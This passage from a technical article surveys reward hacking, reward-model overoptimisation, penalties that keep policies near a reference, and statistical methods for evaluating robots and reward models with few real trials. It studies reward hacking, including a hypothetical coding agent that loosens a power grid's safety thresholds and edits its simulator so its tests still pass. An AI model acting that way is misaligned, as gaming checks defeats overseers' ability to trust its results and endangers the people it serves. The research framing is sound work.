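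With $r=0.8$, the second weight is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy at a chi-squared of 1.5 has a guaranteed true gain of $0.8-0.6\sqrt{0.5}$, or about $+0.38$. A policy that gains two standard deviations at a chi-squared of 20 is guaranteed only $1.6-0.6\sqrt{16}=-0.8$, so it might be worse than the reference policy despite gaining twice as much on the proxy. The ORPO bound is slightly weaker, giving $+0.33$ and $-0.85$ for the same two policies. Both bounds are positive exactly when $\chi^2<g^2/(1-r^2)$, which for $r=0.8$ means less than about 2.8 times the square of the proxy gain.

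The ramp-parking policy is far beyond that point. Its proxy gain is about 3 standard deviations, and its chi-squared is 999, compared with a limit of about 59 at $r=0.92$. The max-min bound is $-9.5$, which is also the policy's actual result, because the true reward in that example is the worst one consistent with the correlation.

A negative bound shows only that the correlation cannot rule out harm, because the true reward is usually not the worst possible one. Liu and colleagues trained a traffic policy whose worst-case return was 268 standard deviations below the reference policy's, yet its true return rose from −1,004 to −750.

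The bound also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. If human drivers never parked on the ramp in the invented example, the correlation $r$ would be 1, and the adversary could make the true reward for parking arbitrarily low without changing $r$. Liu and colleagues leave such state-action pairs out of their worst-case returns and report separately how often each policy visits them.

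### Results in simulation

The penalty depends on the ratio of the two occupancy measures, which an algorithm cannot compute directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the ratio, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the ratio is high. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

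They tested several penalties in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, in a small grid world and on a language model. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives median true returns at the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
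|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic environment and none in the glucose one. Penalising occupancy measures instead of actions made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the glucose environment, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, and chi-squared added little to that. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best median, −10.24. The case for chi-squared over KL is therefore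 stronger in theory than in these results.

The best penalty strength in each case was the one with the highest true return, which engineers do not have during training. Liu and colleagues point this out and choose their own method's correlation parameter by the worst-case return, which they can estimate without the true reward. In all five environments, the policy chosen this way beat the reference policy on the true reward. In the traffic environment it reached −750, compared with −666 for ORPO at its best setting, so greater caution lowered the return there.

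Their results are not a guarantee, though. The reference policy has no proxy gain and no divergence, so its worst-case gain is zero. The max-min policies they report for traffic, the pandemic, glucose and the tomatoes all have negative worst-case returns, so by the method's own objective they are worse than the reference policy. Low values of $r$, which should make the agent most cautious, also gave some of the lowest true returns. With $r$ between 0.1 and 0.6, the glucose policies had true returns between −96,000 and −169,000, against −79,700 for the reference policy. A perfect optimiser would have stayed with the reference policy, so the training or the estimates must have been imperfect. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original discriminator was trained too little. In the pandemic and glucose environments, their own discriminator detected no behaviour outside the reference policy's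 range, and they suspect it may miss rare events.

A narrower adversary assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the next car. It chooses only the weights, so an engineer can read from them which features leave the policy vulnerable. Training against it gave a higher true return than training against the general adversary in both environments tested, −675 compared with −750 in traffic and −9.90 compared with −11.01 in the pandemic. Its worst-case advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the sum.

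All of these methods need a value for $r$, which real trials could supply. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's steps with the true reward, computing the correlation with the proxy, and using the lower end of a confidence interval. If 50 independent labels give a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88. Using 0.67 lowers the guarantee in the example above from $+0.38$ to about $+0.15$. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so 50 of them would carry less information than 50 independent labels. The sample is also likely to miss the error that matters most. In the invented ramp example, 50 random steps have a 95% chance of including no parked car, in which case the measured correlation would be 1 and the penalty would vanish.

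### Overoptimising a reward model

Language-model researchers met the same problem with learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the small models, and tracked the large model's score as the policies moved away from their starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the large model's score, one for picking the best of $n$ responses and one for reinforcement learning:

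$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The score rises at first, while the $\alpha$ term dominates, then falls as the $\beta$ term grows. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The small model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

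This experiment is several years old, but later ones have kept its design. The language-model row in the table above comes from a similar setup, in which the score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the large "true" reward model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation. Liu and colleagues used a proxy with 70 million parameters and a "true" reward model with 8 billion. They also tested an ensemble of several reward models, which reached the highest proxy score but a true score of only 16.12, against 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. Averaging reward models had worked much better in McKinney and colleagues' small grid world. No person judged the responses behind any of these scores, so they show how one reward model fails by the standard of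 another.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can be accurate on its training distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true return. For a given data distribution that covers every state-action pair, a small enough error does ensure low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a high-regret policy. Penalties that keep the policy near a reference do not remove the problem in general.

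A reward model with a low average error can still lead a policy to choose the worst response. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the worst one makes up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the worst one 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, yet the policy that maximises the predicted reward always gives the worst response. An average error below 0.001 would have ruled this out. If the worst response made up one in a million training examples, the error would have to be below 0.000001. The required accuracy depends on the rarest response that the policy could learn to prefer, and engineers seldom know which one that is.

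### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

In the simulated examples, a hacked proxy leads to a bad but limited outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when the outcome would be catastrophic. In one of its examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

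Their argument compares two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. A supremely capable robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

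$$I(R;\tilde R)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the proxy conveys about the true reward. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an uninformative goal, and $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. When $p_{\text{att}}$ is low, a proxy that identifies only one safe outcome is of little use, because the agent probably can't reach that outcome. The proxy has to identify roughly $1/p_{\text{att}}$ safe outcomes.

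Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the uninformative goal gives 0.001, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million. The coin term is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent because they assume that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes and that the agent needs millions or billions of such outcomes. They use the theorem only to combine these estimates.

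The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is not true of human preferences, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because outcomes in a group are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. That may hold for groups of near-identical outcomes, but at least one outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running" is almost always attainable, and the multiplier of a million then falls to nearly one.

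Another assumption is that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly, with full knowledge of the real environment. In practice, an agent trained in a simulator learns only about the simulator, and engineers usually stop its training early. The designers are also assumed to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never revise it. The loop of trial and correction breaks this last assumption, and Marklund and colleagues agree that continual updating should reduce the burden on the original proxy. This helps only if the designers notice the failure and can still act on it. In a real trial, engineers can find loosened safety thresholds with little harm by inspecting the settings, whereas waiting for a blackout to reveal them would do far more damage.

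Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers provide, some proxy and level of optimisation let the agent do better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The agent in this theorem incurs a KL penalty for moving away from those uninformed policies, much as a language model does for moving away from its starting point. The theorem shows that a suitable level exists, but not how to find it.

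### The price of staying close

Regularisation keeps a policy near the reference policy, which limits how much better it can become. In the pandemic environment, training on the true reward raised the return from −12.26 to −2.65, while the best penalised policy reached −10.24, about a fifth of that improvement. In the traffic and glucose environments, policies trained with the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. How much of the improvement remains depends on whether good behaviour is close to what the reference policy already does.

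With $r=0.8$, the ORPO bound can never exceed half the square root of chi-squared, so guaranteeing an improvement of one standard deviation requires a chi-squared of at least 4. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy improves both rewards using only behaviour the reference policy already shows. If improvement requires doing something the reference policy never does, the method cannot certify it.

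The reference policy also has to be good, because a positive bound guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the reference. If the reference is close to the best possible, the new policy is too. Traffic engineers can use a model of human driving and doctors an existing dosing rule, but a robot attempting a new task may have no acceptable policy to start from.

If real trials show that a policy trained with the penalty is better than the reference policy, engineers can make it the new reference, which lets the next round of training move further from the original. Each round needs fresh labels because the proxy's correlation with the objective depends on the policy. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 under human driving may have a much lower one under a policy that has already made the easy improvements.

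## Checking a policy and a reward model with few real trials

Most robotics studies judge a policy on 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Suppose a robot succeeds in 33 out of 50 trials. Its estimated success rate is 66%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 79%. If engineers retrain the policy and see 70% in the next 50 trials, they can't tell whether it improved. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials. Engineers can narrow it with fewer real trials by adding simulated runs to the estimate in a way that doesn't add the simulator's bias.

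### Correcting many simulations with a few paired trials

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. The paper is written for scientists who use machine-learning predictions in fields such as proteomics and astronomy, but a simulator's forecast of a trial can also serve as the prediction.

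Engineers draw starting conditions at random. For $n$ of them they run a paired trial, which gives a real outcome $Y_i$ and a simulated outcome $f_i$. For another $N$ they run only the simulator, which gives outcomes $\tilde f_j$. The estimate of the policy's average real outcome is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the mean difference between reality and simulation.

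The estimate is unbiased because the simulator's average cancels. Over many repetitions, the first term averages $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and the second averages $\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[f]$, so their sum averages $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. This holds even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired starting conditions are a random sample from the same population as the rest. If operators choose easy starting conditions for the real robot, the correction applies only to easy conditions.

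The simulator's quality affects the variance. The two terms come from separate random samples, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},\qquad \sigma_{Y-f}^2=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across the paired trials. With real trials alone, the variance is $\sigma_Y^2/n$. When $N$ is large, simulation therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, that requires a correlation above 0.5.

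In an invented example, 2,000 simulations succeed 80% of the time. In 50 paired trials, the simulator succeeds 39 times and the real robot 33 times, so the correction is −6/50, or −12 percentage points, and the estimated real success rate is 68%. The simulator succeeds in 78% of the paired trials and 80% of the others, so the paired starting conditions are probably slightly harder than average. The estimate adjusts for this two-point difference, which is why it is higher than the 66% observed in the real trials.

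The totals of 39 and 33 don't determine the standard error, which depends on how often the two outcomes disagree in the same trial:

| Outcome of the 50 pairs | 8 disagreements | 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 32 | 26 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 7 | 13 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Both fail | 10 | 4 |
| Estimated success rate | 68% | 68% |
| Standard error | 0.055 | 0.088 |

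Each disagreement is a difference of plus or minus one. With eight of them, the variance of the differences is $8/50-0.12^2$, or about 0.146. Dividing by 50 and adding $0.16/2000$ for the simulations gives 0.0030, so the standard error is 0.055. Real trials alone have a standard error of 0.067, so the simulations make 50 trials as informative as 75. With 20 disagreements, the standard error rises to 0.088, and the 50 trials are only as informative as about 29. In that case the robot succeeds in 67% of the trials where the simulator succeeds and 64% of those where it fails. The simulated result is then almost useless for predicting an individual trial, and subtracting it adds noise. The method is as precise as real trials alone at between 10 and 12 disagreements.

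Running more simulations would barely help in either case. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the first standard error from 0.0547 to 0.0540, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

The correction accounts for the whole difference between the simulated and real outcomes, whatever its causes. If the proxy reward scores the simulated runs and people judge the real ones, the estimate of the true return is still unbiased. But like a single pass-or-fail result, it doesn't separate the simulation gap from the reward gap.

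### How much weight to give the simulator

A natural response to a poor simulator is to give it less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\Big)$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the original estimate, and at $\lambda=0$ it ignores the simulator. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, and the variance is lowest at

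$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

With eight disagreements, the best weight is about 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 0.052. With 20 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.03, and the standard error stays at 0.067, the same as with real trials alone. *PPI++* claims on this basis that the method always improves on intervals from real measurements alone. Methods that train a policy on a mixture of simulated and real data use similar weights.

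The claim holds for large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the method is most attractive when measurements are scarce, but the weight must then be estimated from those same few measurements. They calculate the effect of this exactly, assuming unlimited simulations. For normally distributed outcomes, the method beats using $n$ real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 with 50 trials and 0.35 with 10.

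Using the same trials to set the weight and compute the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. The standard fix is to split the trials into halves and use each half to set the weight for the other. This raises the required correlation to 0.21 with 50 trials and 0.58 with 10. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the best method depends on how often the simulator predicts success and how often its predictions of success and of failure are each right. In one example, Mani and colleagues find that no single method is best across the range of accuracies they consider plausible with 20 trials, but the weighted method is best across the whole range with 50. Engineers with ten trials therefore need prior reason to think the simulator is good.

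### SureSim on a robot arm

SureSim, introduced in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applies prediction-powered inference to a real robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. The researchers gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. They copied the arm, cameras and table into a simulator and added objects from a digital library of more than 2,100. A real run scored 0 if the arm failed to grasp the object and 1 if it completed the task, with partial credit in between.

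The team tested two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by refining random noise step by step. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

Individual trials are hard to predict because the same robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position. The team used matching random seeds in simulation and the real world. For every real starting position, they averaged 20 simulations, shifting the object slightly in each. With these steps, the correlation between paired scores was about 0.7 for the diffusion policy and 0.59 for π0.

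With 60 paired evaluations and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval for the diffusion policy fell from 0.187 to 0.160. SureSim used over 25% fewer hardware trials for the diffusion policy, and over 20% fewer for π0, than the team calculated would be needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. Each of the 60 evaluations for the diffusion policy averaged five runs of the arm, so the reduced number of evaluations still required 300 runs.

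The variance formula suggests a larger saving. For the diffusion policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which should nearly halve the number of trials needed. But SureSim's intervals are valid at any sample size and for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and that guarantee probably reduces the saving.

Simulation didn't help at all when the team repeated the π0 analysis without the hardest of the four starting positions. The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05. The policy averaged 0.98 in reality on the remaining positions, which left little variation to predict. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029. The policy and simulator hadn't changed, which suggests that most of the earlier correlation came from the hardest position being difficult in both simulation and reality.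 A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard conditions may therefore vanish when engineers test only the easy ones.

The experiment also departs from the guarantee's assumption that the extra simulated objects are a random sample from the same population as the real ones, because no library pairs thousands of real objects with digital copies. The team removed extra objects whose category or shape had no real counterpart, but the two groups still differed. π0 averaged 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects, but 0.772 on the extra objects. The combined estimate is therefore near 0.78, almost 0.05 below the real average. This lower estimate is better only if the extra objects represent the robot's future work better than the 120 real objects do.

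*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots on fine manipulation, uses the same design. It builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs.

### Agreement on averages and on single trials

Developers of simulators often report much higher correlations than SureSim's, but these usually compare whole policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned simulator generated videos of six robot policies in 90 sessions each, and the language model GPT-5 judged whether each video showed a success. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is strong evidence that the simulator can rank policies, but prediction-powered inference for one policy needs agreement on individual trials. A simulator that overestimates every policy's success rate by 12 percentage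 points would have a perfect correlation across policies, yet its agreement on individual trials could be as poor as in the example with 20 disagreements.

Correlations across a few policies are also imprecise. *DreamFAR* (2026) presents another learned simulator and reports a correlation of 0.71 across six combinations of policy and task, with 32 runs of each in both simulation and the real world. With six independent points, the standard 95% interval is −0.24 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.71, and 0.85 to nearly 1 for a correlation of 0.983. *DreamFAR*'s simulator also tended to overstate progress. In one T-shirt-folding episode, it reached every stage 5 to 10 seconds before the real robot did.

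The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that when a language model judges generated videos, errors can come from the video or the judge, and it calls for validation against paired real outcomes. One study it describes used over 1,600 real evaluations to check a video model's rankings of eight versions of a policy. A laboratory that can run only 50 trials can't repeat that, so it has to rely on validation done by others, possibly on different robots and tasks.

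### The limit on what an automated judge can save

With language models the expensive measurement is usually an expert's judgement, and the cheap prediction comes from another language model acting as a judge. The same formula combines them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many expert judgements this can save. They consider yes-or-no scores, a random sample of expert judgements and methods that give an unbiased estimate. However many automated judgements are available, the effective number of expert judgements can't grow by more than a factor of

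$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'.

Their main theorem limits that correlation. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so an automated judge can reduce the number of expert judgements needed by at most half. These conditions usually hold for the newest models, which may be better at a task than any model available to judge them.

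A judge that often agrees with experts does not necessarily reduce the number of expert judgements needed. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts on 90 of them. So does a judge that rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. The first judge is useless because its score never varies, while the second has a $\rho^2$ of 0.44, which makes each expert judgement worth 1.8 expert judgements used alone.

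On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found possible factors below 2, many of them well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot responses in place of experts, some factors came close to 2 but none exceeded it. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores did somewhat better. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

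The limit is higher when judging a task is easier than doing it. For example, checking whether a program passes its tests is much easier than writing it, although passing the tests may not be what the user wants. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum factor is $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each expert judgement as useful as 20 without the judge.

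The theorem also covers simulators that predict pass or fail. In the robot example with eight disagreements, the simulator's prediction matches the real result in 84% of trials and the policy succeeds in 66%, so the twofold limit doesn't apply, but the correlation of 0.64 still limits the factor to about 1.7.

### Rare failures

A policy can have a good average result and still fail disastrously on rare occasions, and a small sample is especially likely to miss those failures. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. After 50 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ solves $(1-p)^{50}=0.05$, which gives 5.8%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 6%. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below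 0.1% takes 2,995. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of how often a language model will misbehave after release.

The standard-error formulas above are misleading when all 50 real trials and their simulated twins succeed. Every difference is then zero, so the estimated variance of the correction is zero too. But the robot could still fail in up to about 6% of cases where the simulator succeeds, and 50 pairs would often fail to reveal it. Even if the simulator fails in only 0.2% of a very large number of runs, the real failure rate could be as high as 6%, because the simulations can't rule out failures they don't reproduce.

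Simulation is more useful for choosing which conditions to test in real trials. Suppose 1% of a robot's jobs involve a slippery floor, and the simulator suggests these floors are dangerous. Fifty real trials on slippery floors without a failure would suggest that the failure rate there is at most about 6%, so slippery floors would cause failures in at most about 0.06% of all jobs. Fifty trials on ordinary jobs would probably include no slippery floors. This approach covers only dangers that someone has thought of or that the simulator reproduces.

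*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* develops a more general way to choose trials. It compares six pairings of a statistical model, which predicts results in untested settings, with a rule for picking the next trial. Trials chosen this way can over-represent some conditions, so their plain average may not match the robot's overall success rate. For example, if slippery floors make up 1% of real use but half of the trials, engineers have to give those results 1% of the total weight when they estimate that rate.

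### Using the same trials twice

The calculations so far assume that the engineers chose the policy before they saw the trials. In practice, they often test several versions and keep the one with the best result. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 60%, and each gets 50 trials. The standard error of each result is about 7 points, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to succeed about 70% of the time, although it is no better than the others. In another 50 trials, it will probably succeed around 60% of the time.

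The same bias arises when engineers use real trials to repair a reward or tune a simulator and then test the result on those trials. A simulator with enough adjustable settings can match 50 recorded outcomes and still predict the next 50 badly. The measured differences between the simulated and recorded outcomes would be close to zero, so prediction-powered inference would make almost no correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a version of this problem on housing prices. When a prediction model's training data were reused for the estimate, the confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have.

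The remedy is to reserve some trials for the final test. With 50 trials, engineers might use 30 for selection and repair and 20 for the test. But at a success rate of 66%, 20 trials give a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which is narrow enough to confirm a large improvement but not a small one.

Missing trials can distort an evaluation as much as reused ones. If a safety driver intervenes whenever a car seems about to crash, and the engineers leave those runs out, the remaining trials make the policy look safer than it is. Song and colleagues find that when a measurement's chance of going missing depends on its value, every method they tested is biased, including the plain average of real measurements. Engineers can avoid this by deciding beforehand how to score an interrupted run.

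### Three meanings of calibration

Real trials can test the reward model as well as the policy. If a reward model's numbers guide decisions, they should match what people choose or what happens. This property is called calibration, and it can mean three things for a reward model.

A reward model's predicted preferences are calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose the predicted winner. For example, people should choose the predicted winner in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance. If the model gives 95% for a group of pairs where people choose the predicted winner only 80% of the time, its scores are too far apart for that group. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.94 and 80% to 1.39, so multiplying every score by 0.47 would correct this group without changing the predicted winner of any pair.

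Another way to check calibration is to compare scores with measured outcomes. If a robot's reward model scores a set of runs at 0.7, about 70% of them should succeed. This check requires measuring actual outcomes, because pairwise comparisons of runs determine only the differences between their scores.

The third meaning applies to models that output an uncertainty estimate, such as an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Small samples test these estimates poorly. If the intervals are right, 15 or fewer of 20 outcomes will fall inside them only about 4% of the time, so a result of 15 would be a warning. But if the intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, 20 trials will still produce 16 or more hits 63% of the time, so the overconfidence will usually go unnoticed.

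Recalibration passes a model's scores through a new function, fitted to measured outcomes, that never reverses their order. It can correct the scale of the scores but not a wrong ranking. In this invented example, a robot puts cups on a shelf using four grips equally often:

| Grip | Original score | Cups placed safely | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.50 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Handle | 0.70 | 40% | 0.40 |
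| Side | 0.90 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Base | 0.99 | 60% | 0.70 |

Every original score is too high. The scores also rank the base grip above the side grip, although the side grip is safer. Recalibration can't reverse this ranking, so the closest fit gives both grips the average of their success rates, 0.70. The scores are now perfectly calibrated, because 70% of cups scored 0.70 arrive safely. But a policy trained on these scores won't learn to prefer the side grip, and one trained on the original scores will always choose the base grip. To correct the ranking, the reward model needs new information about what distinguishes the two grips.

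The example also shows why calibration gets worse when the policy changes. Suppose that after training on the original scores, the robot uses only the base grip. The recalibrated score predicts 70% success, but the robot achieves 60%. The reward model and the physics have not changed, but 0.70 was correct only for an equal mixture of two grips, and training has removed the better one. Optimisation tends to shift the mixture this way because it favours behaviour that the reward model overrates.

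Engineers can reuse measurements from an old policy by giving more weight to behaviour that is more common under the new one, but the measurements quickly become less informative as the two policies diverge. A standard approximation estimates how many new measurements the old ones are worth by dividing their number by one plus the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the old one's. At a divergence of 9, 200 old measurements are worth about 20 new ones.

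### Accuracy on pairs and the resulting policy

The usual test of a language-model reward model is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This test is simpler than calibration and needs no new policy or trials, because it can reuse a fixed set of labelled pairs.

Two reward models with the same accuracy can lead to very different policies. Suppose we compare ten responses to a prompt, which form 45 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst response first and orders the other nine correctly gets nine pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. A model that ranks the best response first but gets nine pairs among the rest wrong also has 80% accuracy. A system that generates these ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score would return the worst response with the first model and the best with the second.

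In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served as the true reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a policy for every reward model and measured how much of the gain from training on the true reward each proxy's policy achieved.

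A reward model's accuracy was loosely related to the quality of the resulting policy. The rank correlation was 0.75 when optimisation meant picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. With PPO, policies from reward models of similar accuracy could still differ widely. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so this was a demanding test. The relation also varied by subject. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy on a subject's prompts and policy quality on those prompts was only 0.15 for mathematics, compared with 0.53 for both programming and safety.

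For picking the best of several responses, accuracy was most informative when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, whereas for PPO the most informative tests compared very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so errors near the top matter more. Testing more responses per prompt also made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same total amount of labelling.

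As in the overoptimisation experiments, every "true" reward came from another reward model, here one with the same design as the proxies. The proxies' errors came mainly from randomly reversed labels. Human judges also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and a policy can learn to exploit those consistently. Accuracy might therefore be a worse predictor of how real policies perform than these figures suggest, although the experiment can't show how much worse.

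Drawing the test responses from the language model that the researchers later optimised did not consistently improve the prediction. But those responses came from the model before training, before it could learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so this result does not rule out a benefit from testing on the trained policy's responses. Judging a sample of the trained policy's highest-scoring responses would be a more direct test, and 50 judgements could be enough to reveal a large error there.

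## Inferring the true reward from the proxy and from trials

Fifty trials can show that a reward is wrong without showing what should replace it. The proxy provides further evidence because its designer usually chose it after watching how an agent behaved with it in a few test environments, and that choice contains information about what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

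### What a written reward implies

In their running example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. Her reward puts no penalty on lava, but this isn't evidence that lava is harmless, because a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on all her test maps.

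*RDA* (2026) defines reward design as a search for the reward function whose trained policy best matches an instruction. Inverse reward design instead infers what the designer wanted from the proxy reward she chose, which requires a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward.

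Suppose the true reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. The true weights $w$ are unknown, and the proxy has weights $\tilde w$. A robot that follows the proxy in the training environment $\tilde M$ produces average features $\tilde\phi$, so its true return there is $w^\top\tilde\phi$. The likelihood of the proxy is then

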